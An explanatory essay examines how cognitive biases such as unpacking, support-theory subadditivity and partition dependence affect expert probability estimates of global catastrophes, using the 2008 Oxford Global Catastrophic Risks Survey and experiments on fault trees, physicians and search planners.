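# Cognitive biases in expert estimates of catastrophic risk, and what they do to surveys

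## The 2008 Oxford survey and the terms needed to read it

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could harm people across the whole world at once, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and accidents with new technologies. The most severe outcome is human extinction. Some of these dangers can be estimated from past events. Astronomers, for example, know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Others have no precedent, such as the release of an engineered disease that kills a billion people, or human extinction, which can happen only once.

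Researchers and governments that want a number for a catastrophic risk often ask people who have studied it. Their answers are judgments, and human judgment goes wrong in regular ways, which psychologists call cognitive biases. Some of these errors depend on the person, who may be gloomy by temperament or have a recent disaster in mind. Others depend on how the questionnaire divides up the possibilities, what answer scale it offers, and how the analyst later treats blank answers. The small 2008 Oxford survey is a good test case because its authors listed most of these problems themselves, and because writers on human extinction later cited its headline figure as evidence.

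### The survey and its results

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute in Oxford University's philosophy faculty, held a conference on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008. During the conference, Anders Sandberg, a research fellow at the Institute, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and its director, ran an informal survey asking participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. They reported the results in a five-page paper, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

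The published results cover eight causes of mass death, each at three levels of harm, plus extinction from all causes together. Two of the causes need a word of explanation. Molecular nanotechnology is the idea of building objects, weapons included, with enormous numbers of microscopic machines. Superintelligent AI means artificial intelligence far more capable than any human being. Neither existed in 2008. These are the median answers:

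| Cause, before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI (total killed) | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars (total killed) | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Single biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars (total killed) | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Single biggest nanotech accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
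| Single biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All acts of nuclear terrorism (total killed) | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | n/a | n/a | 19% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers to a question are sorted from lowest to highest, or the halfway point between the two middle answers if there is an even number of them. The 19% in the bottom row therefore means that about half of those who answered put the chance of extinction at 19% or more, and about half at 19% or less. It does not mean that they agreed on 19%, or even that anyone gave that answer. Since 19% would be an unusual guess, it may well be the halfway point between the two middle answers.

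A median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If the most alarmed respondent had changed an answer from 60% to 99%, the 19% would have stayed the same, whereas an average would have risen. That makes the median a sensible choice for what was probably a small group with some extreme views. But the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three people consider two causes of extinction that cannot both happen. Ann gives 10% to the first cause and 1% to the second, Ben gives 1% and 10%, and Carla gives 1% to each. The median for each cause is 1%. But Ann and Ben both put the total at 11%, and Carla puts it at 2%, so the median total is 11%, more than five times the sum of the two medians. None of the three has made a mistake, so a gap between the 19% and the sum of the figures above it would not by itself show that anyone had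 reasoned badly.

The rows also count deaths differently. For both kinds of pandemic and for nanotech accidents, respondents had to consider only the single biggest event, while for the other causes they had to consider all deaths up to 2100. Ten events that killed 150,000 people each would therefore pass the one-million mark if they were wars but not if they were pandemics, so the 60% for natural pandemics is the answer to a stricter question than the 98% for war. The causes also overlap, since deaths in a nuclear war belong in the rows for both nuclear war and all wars, and deaths in a war fought with nanotech weapons would also belong in two rows.

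Reading across the table turns up something that the extinction column alone hides. For a natural pandemic the median falls from 60% at a million deaths to 0.05% at extinction, a factor of 1,200. For superintelligent AI it only halves, from 10% to 5%, and between a billion deaths and extinction it does not fall at all. Respondents seem to have pictured pandemics as coming in all sizes, and AI as a danger that, once it had killed a billion people, would be unlikely to stop there. (This can only be a rough reading, since a ratio of two medians need not match the ratio in any one person's answers.)

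Ronald Bailey, who covered the conference for Reason in *The End of Humanity*, wrote that the presenters thought AI and nanotechnology could cause extinction but did not think nuclear war or nuclear terrorism could. The survey medians fall in the same order: 5% each for AI and nanotech weapons, 1% for nuclear war, and 0.03% for nuclear terrorism. The lectures may have persuaded the audience, the people who came may have already held these views, or the lecturers may have filled in forms themselves, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

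### What the report leaves out

Sandberg and Bostrom do not report how many people answered, what fields they worked in, how many left each question blank, what order the questions came in, or whether people wrote down any number they liked or ticked a range on a scale. Some of this might be clear from the questionnaire, but it does not accompany the report on the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* website, and the university's archive record of the *Global catastrophic risks survey* adds only an abstract and publication details. A copy may survive elsewhere.

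An appendix partly makes up for this. In it, Sandberg and Bostrom plot every answer as a grey dot, shifted slightly so that the dots do not hide one another, with a bar at the median. The plots show how widely opinions varied, which the table does not show. But because all the dots are the same grey, readers cannot trace one respondent's answers across the plots to check whether they are consistent.

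The appendix also lists the causes in a different order. The table runs from the highest extinction median to the lowest, so the authors evidently sorted it after the survey. The appendix starts with nuclear terrorism and nuclear war and ends with all wars and the total. That may be the order of the original form, though the authors do not say so. The order could affect the total, because respondents who have just written down eight separate extinction figures may base it on them, while those asked for the total first have to guess.

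Other documents from the conference give some indication of who the respondents were. People could attend the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* by sending in a form and paying a fee, which was reduced to £40 for students, so the audience probably included people other than invited experts. Bailey, in Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, called the audience on the opening evening small. The Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) cover comets, exploding stars, influenza, insurance, nuclear terrorism and the psychology of millennial movements. Experts on one of these subjects are amateurs on most of the others. None of the survey's eight causes comes from space, so an astronomer who took it would have been an amateur on every row.

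Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to take their numbers with a grain of salt, for two reasons. They had left out blank answers, although some people might have meant a blank as a zero. They also thought that many cognitive biases had probably affected the result, "such as unpacking bias and the availability heuristic", along with "old-fashioned optimism and pessimism". Unpacking bias is the tendency to judge an event more likely when someone spells out the specific forms it could take. The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They did not estimate the size of any of these effects, or say whether removing them would raise or lower the 19%.

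In *Yaaay! We're doomed!*, a blog post written four days after the conference, Sandberg (2008) observed that nearly all the disagreements at the meeting had been about probability of some kind. He wrote that simply asking people for likelihoods was an invitation to "cognitive biases, politics and mixing up probability with concern". The last of these matters because a person who believes that the world neglects some danger has a motive to give it a high probability, whether or not they notice the motive.

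At a workshop the day after the conference, academics and policymakers recommended that governments use methods such as prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes, and the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous estimates after seeing a summary of everyone else's (Tickell, 2008, *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks*). In the same recommendation, they advised governments to watch for cognitive biases in the results. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey was an informal conference questionnaire that used neither method, and they never claimed otherwise.

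### Terms for judging a probability

A *subjective probability* is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that measures how strongly a person expects an event. All the answers in the Oxford survey are subjective probabilities. A respondent who gives 5% to extinction by AI is describing their own expectation, not how often such extinctions have happened.

That raises the question of what it would mean for such a number to be wrong before the outcome is known. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) suggests that the probability that matters for decisions is roughly the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence available now. A person's stated probability can depart from that standard in two ways.

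*Bias* is an error that pushes answers in a consistent direction. *Scatter* is random error, too high for one person and too low for the next. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy has a bias; one that shows a different weight each time you step on it has scatter. In symbols, write one respondent's answer as

*a* = *t* + *b* + *e*

where *t* is the ideally reasonable answer, *b* is a push that all the respondents share, and *e* is a personal error that comes out at zero on average. If the personal errors are independent and someone averages the answers of *n* people, the typical size of the leftover scatter shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. With a hundred respondents it is a tenth of what it is for one. The bias *b* does not shrink at all. (For very small probabilities it makes more sense to let the errors multiply than add, but the lesson is the same, and it holds for medians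 too.) A bigger survey therefore buys protection against scatter and none against bias. For the Oxford survey, where the number of respondents is missing, a reader cannot even work out how much scatter to expect.

A person's probabilities have *coherence* if they obey the rules of probability. Anyone can check this without knowing what will happen. A pandemic that wipes out humanity also kills at least a billion people, so nobody should think extinction from a pandemic is more likely than a pandemic that kills at least a billion. Nuclear wars are wars, so the probability that nuclear wars kill at least a given number of people should not exceed the probability that all wars together do. Extinction from any cause must be at least as likely as extinction from the most likely single cause.

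The Oxford medians pass all of these tests. They must pass if the same people answer both questions and every respondent puts the answers in the right order, but they can also pass when some respondents get the order wrong. Coherent answers aren't necessarily sensible, either. Someone who answered 0% to every question, including the one about a million deaths from all the wars of the century, would be coherent but almost certainly mistaken.

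*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at the 30% level if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Checking calibration, unlike checking coherence, requires many known outcomes.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasting researchers often grade predictions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 19% forecast of human extinction by 2100 scores 0.19², or about 0.04, if humanity is still here in 2100, and 0.81², or about 0.66, if it is not. Over many ordinary questions, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

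This scoring method fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to record a score if it happened. The only score anyone could record is the one for survival, *p*², where *p* is the stated probability, and *p*² is smallest when *p* is zero. A forecaster who said extinction was impossible would therefore get the best recorded score, however great the danger really was. Waiting until 2100 would not fix this, and neither would collecting more forecasts, since there is only one human species whose outcome can be observed.

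The other two columns are easier to check. A historian in 2100 could count the war dead, and some answers may arrive much sooner. Covid-19 has already killed well over a million people, which settles the one-million question for natural pandemics, where the median was 60%, provided that the virus had a natural origin, which is still disputed. But one outcome tells us almost nothing about calibration, because events that deserve a 60% probability should still fail to happen four times in ten. The two highest extinction medians of the eight, for nanotech weapons and AI, are also the hardest to check. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's summary, Michael Brooks, who covered the same conference for *New Scientist*, emphasised that some risks remained unquantifiable, especially those from nanotechnology and AI.

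The evidence about bias therefore has to be indirect. One source is incoherence: if a person's answers break the rules of probability, at least one of them is wrong. Experiments are another source. In a split-ballot experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. If the versions ask for the same thing and the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording has affected them. Both kinds of evidence are available before the outcome is known, but incoherence doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a split-ballot experiment doesn't show which version produced answers closer to the truth.

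Researchers can also ask the same people to forecast events that will be settled within months. Someone who overestimates the probability of those events may also overestimate the probability of extinction. Of the three kinds of evidence, this one comes closest to a test of accuracy, but it assumes that skill or error on short-term, familiar questions carries over to a long-term, unprecedented one, which nobody can verify.

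The Oxford survey provides almost none of this. Readers can't link one respondent's answers together from the published plots, Sandberg and Bostrom mention no alternative versions of the form, and every question they report covered the period up to 2100. To learn how large the survey's biases might be, we have to use studies that asked other people different questions.

### How later writing used the 19%

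Bostrom's 2012 paper, published in *Global Policy* in 2013, became one of the standard statements of the case for worrying about human extinction. In it he calls estimates of 10–20% for the total existential risk this century fairly typical among those who have examined the issue, and adds that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower. He cites two numbers for this range in a footnote. One is the 19% from Oxford, which he attributes to an informal poll among "mainly academic experts". The other comes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Stern's team assumed that figure in order to work out a discount rate, so it is weak evidence of what people who have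 studied the question believe.

The Oxford figure also does not quite match the way Bostrom uses it. His definition of existential risk includes both extinction and futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential, for instance through a collapse from which it never recovers. The 2008 question was only about extinction, so 19%, taken at face value, would be a lower bound on those respondents' estimate of existential risk as a whole. Bostrom also describes the respondents as "mainly academic experts", which is more definite than the wording of the 2008 report, which simply calls them participants. He had organised the meeting and was in a position to know who came, but he gives no count.

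In the same footnote, he cautions that the respondents' views "are not necessarily representative of the wider expert community". That is right, but it concerns who was in the sample. If the Institute had given the same form to a perfect random sample of the world's experts, it would have met this objection, but the form would have introduced the same biases.

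## Unpacking: why spelling out possibilities raises their probability

Sandberg and Bostrom listed unpacking bias first among the errors they suspected in the Oxford answers. Psychologists had been studying it for thirty years by then, and one of the earliest experiments was about a car that would not start.

### Missing branches

Engineers often study how a complicated system might fail by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes into branches. These diagrams matter most where there is little experience to go on, as with leaks from buried nuclear waste. Someone has to decide which branches to draw, and Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when some are missing. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main figures.

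Three groups of college students looked at a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. They estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed by at least a minute were due to each cause, and their estimates had to add up to 100. One group saw six named causes and a last entry, "all other problems". The other two groups saw only three of the six causes, plus the same last entry. That entry is a *residual category*, which covers whatever the list leaves out, so students with a short list should have included the delays from the three missing causes in it.

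| Cause of the delay | Full list (93 students) | First short list (29) | Second short list (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
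| "Other", if it had absorbed the missing causes | n/a | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students with the full list gave 39 points out of 100 to causes that the first short list left out. Students with the short list assigned only about 6 of those points to "other" and the rest to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. In a second study, people with a short list also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start at all, so they had left out some of the probability of the missing causes as well as shifting some to the listed ones.

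Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. Among 13 mechanics with the full list, "other" got 6.0%. Among 16 with the first short list, it got 21.5%, when it should have got 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive as lay people to what was missing. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the 38 points that belonged to the missing causes into "other", while the students had moved about 16%. The groups were small, but the pattern agrees with two later experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, where people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error with shortened lists but still did not fully correct for it.

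Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people judged a branch more important when the researchers drew it as two separate branches. Whoever draws the diagram can therefore raise a cause's share by splitting it, or lower it by leaving it out, without giving anyone new information about cars.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). In probability theory, an event has the same probability however it is described. Tversky and Koehler suggested that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from a natural cause" and "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" describe the same event, but a person may give them different probabilities.

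The theory gives each description *A* a quantity *s(A)*, its support, which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of *A* and *B* must be true, the judged probability of *A* is its share of the total support:

*P(A, B)* = *s(A)* / (*s(A)* + *s(B)*)

Suppose an event has support 2 and its alternative has support 18. The judged probability of the event is 2/20, or 10%. Now someone rewrites the question to list the ways the event could happen. The event itself is unchanged, but the list raises its support from 2 to 4, so the judged probability rises to 4/22, or about 18%. If the rewritten question had instead listed the forms of the alternative and doubled the alternative's support to 36, the judged probability would have fallen to 2/38, or about 5%.

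Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, state the theory's main assumption as a pair of inequalities. If *A* is a general description and *A*₁ and *A*₂ are two separate forms that between them cover it, then

*s(A)* ≤ *s(A*₁ or *A*₂*)* ≤ *s(A*₁*)* + *s(A*₂*)*

In their example, "Joe will fly to Miami this year" has no more support than "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure". The second statement has no more support than the total a person reaches by judging the business trip and the holiday separately and adding the two. The original theory treated the second statement's support as equal to that total, but Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this in 1997 to allow it to be lower. Psychologists call a judgment *subadditive* when the whole receives less than the sum of its parts.

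One easily checked prediction of the formula is that when different people each judge one of three or more competing outcomes, their answers will add up to more than 100%. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, only one of which can occur, and each has support 10. Whoever judges the first weighs it against "anything else", and the other three lose some of their support when they are lumped together. If they lose half, they count for 15 instead of 30, and the first outcome gets 10/25, or 40%. The same is true of the other outcomes, so the four answers add up to 160%. With only two possible outcomes there is nothing to lump together, and the answers should add up to 100%.

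Stronger evidence should increase the excess over 100%. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each was to be guilty. When the story gave more evidence against every suspect, the sum of the five probabilities exceeded 100% by more than when the evidence was thin. The researchers think a person with a strong case against one suspect has less reason to consider the others individually. In their simplest model, the alternatives to *A* keep only a fraction *w* of their combined support, where *w* = 1 − *βs(A)*, *s(A)* is the support for *A*, and *β* is a positive number. With four equally supported outcomes and *β* = 0.02, doubling every outcome's support from 10 to 20 raises the total from about 118% to about 143%. A consistent person would give each outcome 25% in both cases, because the four are equally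 supported.

### Doctors and search planners

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested these predictions on people who estimate probabilities at work. They first gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman who had had pain in the lower right side of her abdomen for 12 hours. A random half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same list with appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease added. The researchers told both groups that the patient had only one condition, so their answers should add up to 100%.

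With the short list, "none of the above" received 50% on average. With the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together received 69%, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. Most of the extra 19 points came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%.

In the next experiment, 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv considered the case of a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% that he would die during this stay, 26% that he would survive the stay but die within a year, 55% that he would live between one and ten years, and 69% that he would live longer than ten. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but the averages add up to 164%. This total is imprecise because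 only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, but the researchers' 95% confidence interval, 134% to 194%, is still well above 100%.

Redelmeier and his colleagues tested whether people simply inflate the probability of whatever a question asks about. They gave the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto and offered only two outcomes. Half judged the chance that the man would survive his stay in hospital, and half the chance that he would die. Their answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If the students had inflated whichever outcome they judged, the total should have been clearly above 100%. The overestimate appeared only when a question named one possibility and lumped several others together.

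The 99% suggests that the estimates were coherent, but it is little evidence that they were accurate. All four groups of physicians in Tel Aviv gave probabilities above the frequencies in the medical literature. Their 14% for death in hospital was therefore too high, and the students' 21% was higher still, even though it was consistent with the 78%.

In the paper's last experiment, which tested a decision, another 148 Toronto medical students read about a woman with lupus, a disease of the immune system, who had come in with fever and headache. Half read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other half read a sentence that also mentioned several more serious conditions, such as bleeding around the brain. In the first group 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% in the second. Medical students already know about all of these conditions, so the longer sentence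 added hardly any information, yet it changed what some of them recommended.

The effect was much smaller among people who plan searches for lost hikers and hunters. In *Cognition in the woods*, Hill (2012) recruited 32 men at a search and rescue conference who had planned an average of about 26 searches each. He showed them a map of where a deer hunter had gone missing, with the search area marked. Everyone first estimated the probability that the hunter was inside the search area and the probability that he was somewhere else. Half then considered five routes by which he could have left the area, and the other half considered five segments of the area. Everyone then estimated both probabilities again.

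On average, the men who had considered the exits raised their probability for "somewhere else" from 19% to 22%, while those who had considered the segments lowered theirs from 16% to 14%. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 men showed the effect, and the more experienced planners were no less prone to it. The changes may have been small because each man had already committed himself to a number a few minutes earlier, whereas the physicians and the students with fault trees saw only one version each.

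A few percentage points on "somewhere else" can still matter, because planners revise their probabilities after each unsuccessful search, and the result depends on where they began. Suppose a thorough search finds a person 80% of the time if he is inside the area. If the team began with a 20% chance that he was outside, one failed search raises it to about 56%. If they began with 5%, it rises only to about 21%, and they may well search the same woods again. Hill reports from earlier work that long delays in finding a lost person most often happen because he had left the search area and the planners were too slow to extend it.

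### Why the answers change

The most obvious explanation is that people forget things. A driver who doesn't see "ignition system" on a list may not think of the ignition. Something similar happens when people recall their own lives. In *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events*, people reported how often specific kinds of event had happened to them, and these figures added up to more than their figure for the general kind, even when the specific kinds did not cover all of it.

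In the heart attack case, the physicians gave too little weight to the other stretches of time because the question drew their attention to one. They cannot have forgotten the others, since nobody who judges whether a man will live more than ten years forgets that he might die sooner. Attention probably contributed to the Stanford result as well. Pain in the lower right abdomen is the textbook sign of appendicitis, so it is hard to believe that many doctors with the short list never thought of it.

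A third possibility is that the categories are unclear. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter motor could count as a battery problem or a starting system problem. When "starting system" is removed from the list, a sensible person could file the cable under "battery". Some of what looks like neglect would then be a difference in how people sort the causes.

People might also infer from the list which causes matter. They reasonably assume that whoever wrote it included the important ones, so a missing cause is probably minor. If that were the whole explanation, there would be little wrong with their reasoning.

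Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate three of these. They observed which causes people could think of unaided and how people sorted causes into categories, and they varied how credible the story behind the fault tree was. Failure to think of causes was a broad problem, and unclear categories added to it whenever the tree's designers could not eliminate them. People had definite ideas about what a credible fault tree should contain, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the shortfall in "all other" to credibility.

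Redelmeier and colleagues also considered hints, and thought they might contribute to the effect but could not explain all of it. The physicians in Tel Aviv knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had no reason to take their own outcome as a hint. In other experiments, people knew that the possibility they were judging had been picked by chance. In one of these, people estimated what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of their own telephone number. The percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100.

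### The pull towards equal shares

Another effect can produce very similar results. People who have to divide 100% among several categories seem to begin with equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know. Psychologists call this *partition dependence*, because the answers depend on how the questioner has partitioned the possibilities. As a rough model, a person's answer *a* for one category on a list of *n* is

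*a* = *λ*/*n* + (1 − *λ*)*p*

where *p* is the probability the person would give on knowledge alone and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull. With *λ* = 0.3, a category that deserves 10% gets 22% on a list of two and 10% on a list of ten. The pull weakens as people know more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis, the discipline that teaches others how to state probabilities, are susceptible to it.

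Unpacking works by bringing possibilities to mind or drawing attention to them. The pull towards equal shares doesn't depend on either, since it also appears when the categories are ranges of a single quantity, such as bands of temperature, where everyone can see the whole scale.

The car figures limit how much of the drop this pull could explain. The model gives each of the seven categories on the full list at least *λ*/7, and mischief got 5.1%, so *λ* was at most about 0.36. The starting system, the ignition, mischief and "other" were four of the seven categories on the full list, but a single category covered them all on the first short list, which had four. The pull alone would therefore have lowered their combined share by at most 0.36 × (4/7 − 1/4), or between 11 and 12 points. Their share actually fell by 33 points, from 46.8% to 14.0%. The pull toward equal shares therefore explains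 at most about a third of the drop, unless it was much stronger for the short list than for the long one.

In the heart attack experiment, each physician faced two categories, one outcome and everything else, so the pull would have been towards 50%. That could have raised the 14% and the 26%, but it could not have pushed anyone's estimate above 50%, and the 55% and 69% were also higher than the published frequencies. The medical students' 99% does not help distinguish the two effects, because two answers that both move towards 50% still add up to 100%.

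### When a longer description lowers the answer

Spelling out an event does not always make it seem more likely. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States a set of short stories. One was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hates "some types of pets". Others were given "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third group "horses or some other types of pets". All three descriptions mean the same thing if tarantulas and horses count as pets.

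Across the stories, the plain version averaged 56.2%. Adding a typical example such as tarantulas made almost no difference (57.3%), but adding an unlikely one such as horses lowered the average to 44.6%. Such judgments are *superadditive*, meaning that people judge a description more likely than the same description with its parts spelled out. In an earlier experiment, Hadjichristidis and other colleagues had found that students thought "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" less likely than "death from a natural cause".

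Their explanation is that people who read a general description think of its typical forms, so mentioning a typical form adds nothing, while mentioning an odd one makes them include something they would otherwise have ignored. Two other groups of students spent a minute studying a list of words that included the examples before answering the plain question. They gave about 55% whichever examples they had seen, so having horses fresh in memory made no difference when the question did not mention them.

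But an additional possibility, however unlikely, should never lower a total. The judged total can fall if people average the evidence for the parts instead of adding it. If the typical form has support 10 and the odd one has support 2, adding gives 12 and averaging gives 6. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, had already found signs of averaging in two studies where people very often rated "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone. The participants had not misread "or" as "one or the other but not both". Hadjichristidis and his colleagues suspect that people average when they judge by resemblance, as with Sarah's character, and add when they judge by how often things happen.

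The experiment used only eight stories, one of which the researchers dropped, and the difference was clear when they compared students but less clear when they compared stories. Other researchers have also found the effect, though. Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite 1999 experiments by Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz, in which people gave two opposite possibilities a combined probability of less than 100% when there was little evidence for either. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues reported the same contrast between typical and odd examples.

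These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. Sarah's judges gave one number for a whole description, whether or not it mentioned an example. This tests the first inequality in support theory, for which the evidence is mixed. Rottenstreich and Tversky themselves predicted an increase from this kind of unpacking three times and found it twice. The students with the car and the doctors at Stanford gave a separate number for every entry on the list, and the researchers added the numbers up. The increase from separate numbers looks much more dependable. Mentioning a few examples in a question may raise the answer, lower it or leave it unchanged, but asking for a separate number for each cause will probably produce a larger total than a single question would.

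### Which answer to believe

When a packed question gets 10% and an unpacked version gets 18%, the second answer is based on more possibilities but isn't necessarily more accurate. It is probably an improvement if the list reminded respondents of real causes they had forgotten. It may be an exaggeration if they already knew about those causes and the list only drew their attention to them. If the list included an odd example and the estimate fell, the lower figure is probably the worse one, because adding a possibility cannot make an event less likely.

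In the fault tree experiments, the 46.8% that "other" should have received comes from other students' estimates, not from repair records. Those students might have exaggerated the ignition because they had just seen it named, so the experiments, though often read as evidence that short lists give wrong answers, don't settle the question.

Comparing estimates with real frequencies can settle the matter, and the heart attack study comes closest to doing that here. Each of the four groups of physicians judged one named outcome, with the others lumped together. All four gave estimates above the published figures, so the packed alternatives had clearly received too little probability in that setting. But no group judged the same outcomes with the alternatives spelled out, so the study cannot show how much closer to the published figures the physicians would have come.

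A better test would be a split-ballot experiment with packed and unpacked versions of many questions that resolve within a year or so, so that researchers could compare Brier scores. For events given 10% in the packed version and 18% in the unpacked one, the packed answers would score better if fewer than about 14% of the events happened, and the unpacked answers would score better if more did. The test would have to cover several subjects, because the version that works better for elections might not work better for epidemics.

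### Unpacking the alternatives as well

Redelmeier and his colleagues did not think there was any simple way to remove the effect. They advised doctors to break up broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, so that they would not weigh one specific diagnosis against a vague "something else". They particularly recommended spelling out the alternatives to a favoured diagnosis, to reduce overconfidence.

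The numbers from the earlier example show why this might help. Here a list doubles the support of whatever it describes.

| What the question spells out | Support for the event | Support for the alternative | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| The event only | 4 | 18 | 18% |
| The alternative only | 2 | 36 | 5% |
| Both | 4 | 36 | 10% |

The two increases in the last row cancel out only because they are equally large. If the list of alternatives raised their support by half, to 27, the answer would be 4/31, or about 13%. Spelling out both sides moves the answer back towards its starting value, but that value may have been wrong. The method also depends on a fair choice of examples, since listing far-fetched alternatives might lower their support instead of raising it.

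Another approach is to let people answer separately and then scale their figures down to total 100%. Dividing the four heart attack figures by 1.64 turns them into about 9%, 16%, 34% and 42%. The results are coherent, but scaling assumes that every group exaggerated by the same factor, and the theory gives no reason to expect that. Scaling also requires a complete set of outcomes, only one of which can occur.

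Doctors usually have that, or something close to it, because the alternative to one diagnosis is another diagnosis. Estimating the chance of a disaster by a certain year is harder because the alternative is mainly that the disaster does not happen, and people seldom think of that as having different forms. But an outbreak can die out before anyone notices, a weapon can fail, or a government can back down in a crisis. A questionnaire could list those possibilities too.

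## What unpacking does to a list of catastrophes

The Oxford form included questions about eight causes of extinction and about extinction from any cause, so readers can compare the estimates for individual causes with the overall estimate.

### Adding up the medians

The eight extinction medians from 2008 add up to 17.58%:

5 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 17.58

Addition is correct if each possible extinction has only one cause, since humanity can die out only once. But a respondent may have meant each figure as the chance that a cause would kill everyone if nothing else did so first. If the causes are also independent of one another, the chance of escaping all eight is

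0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 ≈ 0.836

and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 16.4%.

Both results are below the stated total of 19%, so one person could hold all nine opinions without contradiction. Adding the rows leaves 1.42 percentage points for causes that the form did not list, and treating the causes as independent leaves about 2.6. The 1.42 points are a minimum, because if the rows overlap, addition counts some extinctions twice and the true remainder is larger.

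The Oxford respondents' estimates for the separate causes did not add up to more than their estimate for the total, which is better than the experiments on unpacking might lead one to expect. The physicians in Tel Aviv, for example, gave figures that added up to 164%. If the Oxford respondents had inflated their estimate for each cause that much without inflating the total, their estimates for the causes could easily have added up to more than the total.

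But coherent medians can come from incoherent people. Here are three invented respondents who consider two causes of extinction and the total:

| | First cause | Second cause | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 10% | 1% | 5% |
| Eva | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| Finn | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 5% |

All three are mistaken, because each thinks extinction from one particular cause is more likely than extinction from any cause at all. The medians nevertheless look consistent, with a margin of three points.

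How much this matters depends on whether the same people were pessimistic about every risk. If the respondents ranked in the same order on every question, the same person would give the median answer each time and the medians would add exactly. Some later evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) estimated the chances of various disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological and nuclear risks. If the Oxford respondents were similar, their medians came closer to adding up than those of Dev, Eva and Finn.

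However, the respondents may differ from row to row. Sandberg and Bostrom excluded blank answers separately for each question, so some people whose answers were counted in the 19% may be missing from the 5% for AI, and vice versa.

The order of the questions could matter even more. If respondents worked out the total from the eight figures above it, their answers would be coherent even if those figures were inaccurate. Someone who doubled every estimate and then added them would still pass the test.

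### Wars, weapons and double counting

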